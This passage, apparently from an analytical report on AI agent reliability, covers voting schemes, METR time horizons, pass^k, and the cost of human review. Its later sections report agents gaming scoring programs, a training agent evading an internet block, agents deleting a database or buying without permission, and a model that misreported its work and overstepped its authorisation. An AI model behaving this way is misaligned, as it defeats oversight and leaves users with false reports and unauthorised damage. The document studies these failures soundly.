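Move 10,241 was one exception, needing 18 votes before the right answer was far enough ahead. In sample wrong replies, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2. Two of the competing wrong answers made the same illegal move but described the resulting position differently, which split the votes for that move.

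Discarding long and badly formatted replies also helped. It hardly changed the average error rate, since such replies were rare, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, usually because the model had become confused and kept repeating the same reasoning.

### Less regular work

Meyerson and colleagues also let the model divide up the work itself. It split a multiplication into two smaller problems, split those again where necessary, and chose both the splits and the answers by voting. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every problem in a test with five-digit factors and about 95% of those with six-digit factors. This result is preliminary and the task has a well-known method, but the model still had to find the steps itself.

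On another regular puzzle, voting on single moves failed much sooner. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave o4-mini a strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for one move per call, again requiring the winning move to lead by three votes. The method failed with more than 11 checkers on each side, and the 11-checker puzzle takes only 143 moves. Most moves had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time and usually made the same mistake, so extra votes didn't help.

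These errors resemble the counting failures described earlier. In the samples that Pushkin and Abbé inspected, o4-mini correctly identified which checker to move but left one out when copying a long row of identical red checkers. In the Tower of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, which makes the position easier to copy. Numbering the checkers might prevent these mistakes, although Pushkin and Abbé haven't tested this.

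They did test a different remedy. When the votes on a move disagreed, the model predicted eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. The system then took a vote among the predictions for the disputed move. The model more often got a difficult move right when it started from an earlier position than when it started at that move. This let o4-mini solve puzzles with 13 checkers on each side in about three quarters of attempts, using four to five times as many tokens as ordinary voting. The method doesn't help when the first votes all agree on a wrong answer, because the system then accepts that answer without making the extra predictions.

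In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested a longer task that voting could only partly cover. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a short fingerprint. This takes 196 tool calls, and the model has to carry four large numbers correctly from one round to the next. With ordinary programs doing the arithmetic, 34 runs on one provider's servers produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those were correct. Another 71 runs there produced none, though some were development runs that Pai and Xian had stopped early. The success rate across all 105 runs was 20%.

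Seven long runs skipped exactly the same eight rounds, 40 to 47, so the failures were not random. The model also failed early when the software removed its previous reasoning from the conversation. In the running-total test, by contrast, removing old reasoning may have protected models from their earlier mistakes. The results may differ because the running total appeared in every visible answer, while the MD5 model relied on its reasoning to keep track of the procedure.

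In a harder version, one copy of the model ran the procedure and other copies did the arithmetic, with three votes on each calculation. Voting corrected most of the arithmetic mistakes, and nearly all the remaining failures happened because the copy in charge passed on a wrong number. Voting worked for the calculations because the system could repeat each one separately, but the copy in charge went through the whole procedure only once, with no vote on its decisions.

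Voting also needs a way to recognise that two answers agree. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that a vote over five answers improved results on a set of short programming problems by only two percentage points, because correct programs can be written in many ways and so don't match. Running the programs on test cases would solve this, but only for mistakes the tests can detect.

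## How reliable are AI agents on long, realistic tasks?

Running totals, MD5 and the Tower of Hanoi all have known methods, so a tester can count the steps. Most paid work has no fixed list of steps, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR tests AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a command line.

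### How METR estimates a time horizon

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists values for newer models.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it relies on an expert's estimate instead. The agent tries each task six times. (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs per task for earlier models.) A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

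METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time t. It can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × 0.25^(1/β). Both horizons are points on the same curve, so the 80% figure isn't a separate measurement.

METR's time horizons for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to the LessWrong post *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Those values imply a β of about 0.8. With a curve that gentle, a task has to be less than a fifth as long for the success rate to rise from 50% to 80%.

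The curve is gentle because human time only partly predicts whether an agent will succeed. If it predicted success perfectly, the agent would complete every task up to some length and none beyond it, and the two horizons would be the same. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and succeeded sometimes on the rest. A user who knows only that a task takes two hours therefore can't tell whether GPT-5 can do it reliably.

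Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI, using 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems. He replaced the straight line in METR's method with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for these systems than a two-minute one. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. An agent's horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

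If Fithian's curve is right about this flat stretch, a user who is unhappy with the error rate on half-hour tasks would barely reduce it by giving the agent only five-minute tasks.

### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

As of October 2026, METR listed Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. When METR added the model in May, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

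METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* why the estimate is so uncertain. METR's task suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and the human times for the long ones are more often guesses. The best models also solve nearly every task in the suite, so there are few failures to show where their success rate starts to fall as tasks get longer.

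One broken task or one lucky run could add ten hours or more to the estimate. Suppose a suite has ten 16-hour tasks, the horizon depends on those alone, and β is 0.8. An agent that solves five of them has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. If it solves six, the horizon is about 27 hours, and if it solves seven, about 46.

Cheating can have an even larger effect. An agent cheats when it gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. METR didn't consider its figures for that model robust. Counting every such run as a failure gives the lower figure, which may understate the model's ability because it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. But the lower figure is more relevant to unsupervised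 use, because an agent that cheats leaves the user with unfinished work that appears complete.

METR has since changed its tests. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. The 16-hour limit applied to the suite used for Mythos Preview.

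Such changes don't always move the estimates much. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

### The half-life model

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler description of how success falls with length. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time that a task takes, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The success rate then halves every time the task gets longer by a fixed amount h, the agent's half-life:

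S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

This is the continuous version of the pⁿ formula for independent steps. The half-life is the 50% horizon, and the horizon for any other success rate s is

t = h × log₂(1/s).

By this formula, an agent's 80% horizon is about 0.32 times its half-life, and its 99% horizon is about 0.0145 times its half-life. For an agent with a 16-hour half-life, those horizons would be just over five hours and about 14 minutes.

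The model uses a single number to account for why task length has to fall so much when AI agents must be more reliable. However, it predicts an 80% horizon that is too long for each of these three AI models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, METR | 80% horizon, constant failure rate | METR's 80% horizon as a share of the 50% one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 0.18 |
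| Claude Opus 4.6 (first estimate) | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 4 h 40 min | 0.07 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | At least 5 h 9 min | At most 0.19 |

(METR made the first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 before correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026.)

The next table compares the two curves across a range of task lengths. METR's curve is calculated from GPT-5's two horizons, and the other curve uses a half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes.

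| Human time for the task | Success rate on METR's curve | Success rate with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| 5 minutes | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88.1% |
| 1 hour | 66.2% | 73.8% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 23.1% | 4.8% |

On METR's curve, the agent does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than the half-life model predicts. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. It fails at a constant rate within each group, so Ord's assumption holds for each task. Across all tasks, though, its 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is only 44 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. The short 80% horizons are therefore poor evidence against a constant failure rate within a task, though they do show that one half-life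 can't describe a varied set of tasks.

The objections to the pⁿ formula also apply to the half-life model. Agents can fix some of their mistakes, and most of the risk in a three-hour task may lie in one difficult decision.

### How long is the 99% horizon?

An 80% success rate is far too low for most unsupervised work, and 99% would be a more useful standard. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and that they would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people doing them.

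By the 3/n bound, showing that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on tasks of a given length takes about 300 different tasks of roughly that length, with no failures. The whole collection that Fithian analysed has 228 tasks, ranging from a few seconds to many hours. Faulty tasks would also matter more at this level of reliability, since one wrongly scored task in 100 is enough to limit a perfect agent's measured success rate to 99%.

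Any 99% horizon for a current model is therefore an extrapolation, and the answer depends heavily on the curve. For Claude Mythos Preview, taking the 50% horizon as exactly 16 hours, three reasonable calculations give three different results:

| Assumption | Extrapolated 99% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate, matched to the 50% horizon | 14 minutes |
| Constant failure rate, matched to the 80% horizon | 8 minutes |
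| METR's logistic curve through both horizons | 4 minutes |

The first and third estimates also move in opposite directions when the 50% horizon changes. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed at 3 hours 6 minutes, the first estimate would double to 28 minutes, while the third would drop to less than one minute. The third would drop because better results on long tasks would flatten the curve, which implies more failures on short tasks.

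That can't be how the agent behaves, since learning to do longer tasks doesn't by itself make a model worse at short ones. It happens because a logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, and the long tasks help set both. Fithian's nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes also casts doubt on these estimates, because all but the shortest fall inside it. If difficulty hardly changes there, an agent may reach 99% on tasks of all those lengths or none.

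METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed very similar trends. That seems plausible, but a similar growth rate doesn't settle whether the 99% horizon is now 14 minutes or 14 seconds.

### Succeeding every time

A time horizon averages over many tasks and many attempts. Someone who runs the same job every night, such as compiling a sales report, has a different question: will it work every time? The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k independent attempts. If the agent's success rate on task i is pᵢ and there are T tasks, then

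pass^k = (1/T) Σᵢ pᵢᵏ.

An average success rate doesn't determine pass^k. All three agents in the next table complete 50% of their tasks on average.

| Agent | One attempt | Both of two attempts | All of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds half the time on every task | 50% | 25% | 3.1% |
| Always succeeds on a third of tasks, never on a third, half the time on the rest | 50% | 41.7% | 34.4% |
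| Always succeeds on half the tasks, never on the other half | 50% | 50% | 50% |

For a given average a, pass^k ranges from aᵏ, when the agent is equally likely to succeed on every task, to a, when it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest. The agent in the middle row resembles GPT-5 on METR's two-hour tasks. Its pass^5 is more than ten times that of the agent in the first row, though the two would tie on a leaderboard of average scores.

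Developers more often report pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. For the middle agent, pass@5 is 65.6%, almost twice its pass^5. Pass@5 is the right measure for a user who can recognise a correct result and discard the rest, such as a mathematician with a proof-checking program. It is misleading for anyone who will accept the agent's first result.

Companies rarely publish pass^k for new models, but OpenAI gave one figure in November 2026. It said GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In this test, models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport.

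From that figure alone, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5% to 91%. It would be 62.5% if the model always got the same remaining questions wrong, and 91% if it had a 9% chance of failing on every question. Five correct attempts also don't show that the model will always get a question right. If it gets a question right 90% of the time, it has a 59% chance of passing all five attempts, so it would probably fail some of the 62.5% if OpenAI ran more attempts.

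Pass^k isn't the right measure for every job. If a company processes each invoice only once, its error rate is the average failure rate, however the failures are distributed. Repeated runs are still useful for telling random errors from systematic ones.

### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure several properties besides success on every run. They borrowed their list from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have to certify a system before anyone depends on it. The list has four parts and twelve measures in total.

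An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way each time it repeats a task. Rabanser and colleagues compare the outcome of each run, the actions the agent took, their order, and the time and money used. An agent that refunds the right amount but takes different steps each time is harder to audit.

The researchers measure robustness by changing something that shouldn't matter and dividing the new success rate by the old one, capping the score at 1. They reword the instructions in five ways, rename data fields or change date formats, and make tools fail with 20% probability. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% after rewording scores 0.9.

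To measure predictability, the researchers have the agent rate its confidence after each task, then test the ratings for calibration and ranking. Their combined measure is based on the Brier score, the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If an agent is 90% confident, the squared difference is 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails.

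Safety concerns the damage done by failures. A language model reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules, such as changing a booking without checking the customer's identity. The score is

1 − (share of runs that break a rule) × (average severity of those violations),

with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three parts. They argue that an agent which behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would otherwise look excellent.

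Rabanser and colleagues first released their results in February 2026. The later conference version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task in two benchmarks five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used only the remaining 26.

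Over the 24 months in which the models were released, overall reliability rose only slightly, and much less than accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The four parts of reliability also changed in very different ways.

| Part | What changed in newer models |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes still vary a lot between runs; smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so |
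| Robustness | Nearly all models cope well with failing tools and changed formats; many still stumble over reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration is much better; the ability to tell successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | The newest models break far fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation |

Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, though here too they gained less in reliability than in accuracy. Agents were better at repeating the same kinds of action than at repeating them in the same order.

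The conclusion that reliability lags behind capability needs some care, because a model can improve and still score lower on consistency. For one task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate, so an agent that always fails scores 1. If a better model solves that task nine times out of ten, the score drops to 0.64, although any user would prefer that model. Its pass^5, the chance of succeeding on all five attempts, rises from zero to 59%. A model that starts to solve some tasks only part of the time, after always failing them, will therefore look less consistent. This may explain part of the flat result on GAIA, where the harder tasks leave more room for such changes.

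Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other measures are possible and that two benchmarks are a small sample of what agents do. They also ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software, which can affect results substantially. But their main practical finding doesn't depend on the formula. Frontier agents still often fail at tasks they have shown they can do, and they can't reliably identify when they fail.

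### Benchmarks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Each comes with complete instructions and a result that a program can score, and METR measures its length by how long it takes people who are new to the project. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at its own researchers' work. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Despite these large gains, the agents were still well below the level that METR's horizons suggest. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% success rate at about three hours.

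For OpenAI's agents, the type of task is a better guide to the chance of success than its length. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

The gap looks wider at higher success rates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used company data to estimate 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Naam calculates that forecasts based on METR's trend are 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI.

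Those multiples compare real work with projected horizons. Against the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview, the gaps are about 21-fold and 12-fold. Part of the difference comes from how METR timed its tasks. It used generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist may finish one of the tasks up to ten times faster. That could account for most of the gap at OpenAI. But OpenAI's agents in October were probably stronger than Mythos Preview. If so, more remains to be explained, and the messiness of real work is the most obvious explanation.

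Agents do worst on tasks that no program can score. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

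## How much autonomy can an unreliable model be given?

A model that falls short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee can still be worth using, as a trainee is, if somebody catches its mistakes before they do harm. How much autonomy it should have depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how likely someone is to catch it.

### Four degrees of autonomy

The table shows four ways for a shop to use a model that handles refunds.

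| Degree of autonomy | What the model does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Suggests whether to refund a customer | Decides, and sends the money |
| Acting after approval | Prepares the refund | Approves or rejects it before the money goes out |
| Acting with later review | Sends the refund | Checks refunds afterwards and reverses mistakes |
| Acting alone | Sends the refund | Nothing, unless a customer complains |

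One job can involve several degrees of autonomy. A programming agent might edit files alone but need approval to publish the result. A model's autonomy in practice can also differ from what the rules specify. A clerk who approves every refund without reading it is in effect letting the model act alone.

### What a check is worth

Let ε be the chance of an error on a task, L the loss from an error, and d the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Without review, errors cost εL per task on average. If a reviewer checks every task before it takes effect, at a cost of c per task, the average cost is c + (1 − d)εL. Review is therefore worth its cost when

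c < dεL.

If a model makes errors on 1% of tasks, each error costs $10,000, and a reviewer catches 80% of errors, it is worth paying up to $80 a task for review. The errors that the reviewer misses still cost $20 a task on average.

The same quantities determine whether to use the model at all. In the next table, the model saves $60 of labour per task, review costs $30, and L and d are unchanged.

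| Error rate | Average gain per task, acting alone | Average gain per task, acting after approval | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 | $28 | Let it act alone |
| 0.5% | $10 | $20 | Require approval |
| 1% | −$40 | $10 | Require approval |
| 2% | −$140 | −$10 | Don't use the model |

If an error cost $100 instead of $10,000, letting the model act alone would be the best choice even at an error rate of 30%. The error rate at which a model is reliable enough to work unsupervised therefore depends on how much an error costs.

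Users don't know ε exactly, and it takes a lot of evidence to show that it is small. Skipping a $5 check on these $10,000 tasks makes sense only if the error rate is below 0.0625%. Showing that takes about 4,800 tasks without an error, by the 3/n bound.

Review costs less when a model can flag the tasks it is likely to get wrong. Suppose it makes ten errors in 1,000 tasks and flags 100 tasks as doubtful, six of which contain errors. The error rate among the flagged tasks is 6%, so checking one is worth up to $480. Among the other 900 it is about 0.4%, so checking one is worth only $36. If a check costs $50, the user should check only the flagged tasks.

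The rule uses average losses, which can hide rare disasters. If 999 out of 1,000 errors cost nothing and one costs $10 million, the average loss is $10,000 per error, but a small firm might not survive the $10 million error. For a similar reason, Rabanser and colleagues treat any worsening of their safety measures as violating a hard constraint.

### Can anyone undo the mistake, or notice it?

A reviewer who checks work afterwards can only repair the damage. If repairing an error costs R, later review is worth its cost when

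c < dε(L − R).

With the earlier numbers and a repair cost of $500, the limit is $76 a task, almost as high as the limit for approval beforehand. With a repair cost of $9,000, it falls to $8. If nobody can undo the error, R equals L and the limit is zero, although the reviewer may still learn something that prevents the next error. Later review therefore suits an edit to a document with saved versions much better than a payment to a stranger.

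The loss also depends on how long an error goes unnoticed. A wrong price that costs a shop $100 a day will have cost it $9,000 if no one notices for 90 days. People notice quickly when a program crashes, but a slightly wrong total in a sales report can go unnoticed for months. And d is unlikely to be the same for every task. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study often accepted wrong answers to hard questions, so reviewers may catch the smallest share of errors on the tasks where the model makes the most.

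Even if a monitoring system raises an alert quickly, people may not stop the agent in time. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, an agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run.

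### A thousand copies of one mistake

If 1,000 tax offices apply a new rule, and the clerk in each has an independent 1% chance of misreading it, about ten offices will get it wrong, and the chance that more than 25 do is below one in 10,000. If all the offices instead use copies of one model, with a 1% chance that every copy misreads the rule in the same way, the expected number of wrong offices is still ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

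Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes. If any two copies' errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the number of errors among N copies is

√(Nε(1 − ε)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]).

If 1,000 copies each have an error rate of 1%, the standard deviation of the total number of errors is about 3 when the errors are independent and about 32 when the correlation between any two copies' errors is only 0.1.

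If each office that makes an error does the same amount of harm, correlation between the errors doesn't change the average harm. It matters when harm grows faster than the number of errors, for instance because the appeals staff can handle ten bad decisions but not 1,000. Shared errors can also be easier to fix, because once somebody finds the mistake, a single change to the prompt may correct every copy, whereas ten clerks' separate mistakes have to be found one by one.

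The errors of a model's copies can probably be highly correlated, since the reasoning models Althoubi tested often repeated the same wrong answer to a question. Copies in different offices would receive differently worded requests, which might make their errors less alike.

Shared errors also weaken review when the reviewer is another copy of the model. If every copy shares 60% of the model's errors, and the reviewing copy catches none of those but 90% of the rest, it catches 36% of all errors (d = 0.36). In the $10,000 example, this lowers the maximum value of the review from $80 to $36.

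### Does acting alone demand more reliability than models have?

Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues argue that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it should have to be. They contrast coding assistants, whose output a person approves before it takes effect, with customer-service chatbots, whose output is the final action. In their view, a 90% success rate can be good enough for an assistant even if nobody can predict the failures, but not for a system that works on its own.

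Three incidents show that agents judged capable in internal tests can do real damage. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, made a purchase without the required confirmation from the user. A New York City chatbot advised businesses to break the law. Without a count of successful runs, however, these incidents don't give an error rate.

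The cost rule supports this position for expensive or irreversible actions. It doesn't support a general ban on unsupervised use at 90% reliability, because an agent that files newsletters in the wrong folder one time in ten does little harm. The position also relies on human reviewers to catch a supervised agent's mistakes, and they become less reliable as the volume of work grows.

### People make mistakes too

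A common reply is that people also make mistakes, so it is fairer to compare a model with the person who would otherwise do the job. Human mistakes are easy to find, even in the answer keys of the tests used to judge models. If we require a model to make no mistakes but don't require this of people, we could end up keeping a person who is less accurate than the model.

But a lower error rate isn't enough to show that the model is safer. If a person errs on 2% of tasks and the average error costs $1,000 because colleagues usually notice it early, errors cost $20 a task. A model that errs on 1% of tasks, in ways nobody expects, could cost $50 a task if its average error costs $5,000. Firms have also built their checks around the mistakes people tend to make. A manager who looks closely at large, complicated invoices and skims the small ones would miss a model's occasional error in simple arithmetic.

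A proper comparison would give people and models the same work, with the same checks, and add up the losses from their mistakes. Most of the evidence compares only scores, and the results are mixed. Frontier models beat nearly everyone at competition mathematics but fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. The fact that people also make mistakes is a good reason not to demand perfection from models, but that argument has to be made separately for each job.

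### Can cheap checks make up for a bad worker?

Another view is that unreliable workers are useful whenever checking takes much less effort than doing the work. Meyerson and colleagues' million-move run is a strong example, since inexpensive votes made up for a small model's errors. Rabanser and colleagues partly accept this view for coding assistants, which they say became widely used despite imperfect reliability because people review the output.

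If each attempt costs m, each check costs c, and a share p of attempts are right, a perfect checker yields one correct result for an average cost of

(m + c)/p.

If each attempt costs $1, each check costs 10 cents and the model succeeds 20% of the time, a correct result costs $5.50 on average. That could be good value for a mathematician with a proof-checking program.

Most checkers also accept some wrong results. Let a be the share of wrong results that pass, and assume that every correct result passes. If the user keeps requesting attempts until one passes, the chance that the accepted result is wrong is

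(1 − p)a / (p + (1 − p)a).

| Share of attempts that are right | Accepted results that are wrong, if 1% of wrong attempts pass | Accepted results that are wrong, if 10% of wrong attempts pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 28.6% |

With the worst worker in the table, more than a quarter of the accepted results are wrong even if the checker catches 90% of wrong attempts. Each extra attempt gives the model another chance to produce an error that the checker misses. An agent that exploits its scoring program, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in some of METR's tests, raises a, the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts.

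Human checking also usually takes considerable effort. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of verifying its output.

### What happened to review at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they go in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

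The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By the end of the study, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company coped mainly by automating review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
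| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

With three times as many pull requests, these shares mean that roughly nine times as many received no human review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers with twice the load probably read less carefully, although a silent approval can follow a careful reading. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically. Much of its code had moved from "acting after approval" towards "acting alone", without anyone having found that the models had become reliable enough.

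Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and in the two weeks after merging a change written by AI, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The data also can't separate several possible explanations: developers may have given AI the safer changes, the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, the human reviews may have been catching little, or the damage may not have surfaced yet.

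The company is a fairly easy place to test light supervision, because programmers can usually undo a bad change. It also gave its staff AI tools without spending limits and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. Still, the study is a serious problem for the claim that checking continues to take little effort, because human review became the bottleneck when AI made writing code faster. He and colleagues recommend that firms set targets for the depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes can be merged without human review.

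OpenAI's own researchers supervise agents in a different way, by steering them during the job. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. The figure is rough, because an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. An intervention also needn't mean that the agent had made a mistake, since the researcher may have changed their mind.

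These agents can still be valuable. A researcher who spends 20 minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour task has saved most of a day. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That is good evidence that supervised agents are useful, but little evidence that they can be left alone with tasks of this length.

### Mistakes and unauthorised actions

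An agent that refunds $84 instead of $48 has made a mistake. If it was told to ask first but refunds the right amount without asking, it has reasoned correctly about the amount but exceeded its permission. Two of the three incidents that Rabanser and colleagues cite, the deleted database and the unconfirmed purchase, were failures of this second kind. The third was a mistake, because the New York chatbot gave wrong answers.

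The difference affects both the possible loss and which remedies work. A wrong refund costs at most the amount the agent could pay out, but an agent that goes looking for other tools and accounts can cause losses that nobody included in L. A more capable agent may be more dangerous because it can get past more obstacles. Majority voting won't help if most copies choose the same unauthorised shortcut. If an agent also misreports what it did, reviewers catch fewer of its errors, so d falls.

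### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's report, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding work without human help. But it was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe.

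*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on describing its work to users. Jain described a trade-off with what the company calls laziness, a model's tendency to give up when a task gets difficult, on which GPT-6.1 Astra had improved. Training a model to push past obstacles could plausibly help it work through bugs but also lead it to act without permission, which is dangerous.

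The decision shows that a more capable model can be less suitable for unsupervised work. The press accounts give no rates for how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped.

Results for two other models, both from OpenAI, depend heavily on the test. One OpenAI evaluation checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Yet Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. In OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra still drew flags for serious misbehaviour, though about half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol.

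### What has happened since

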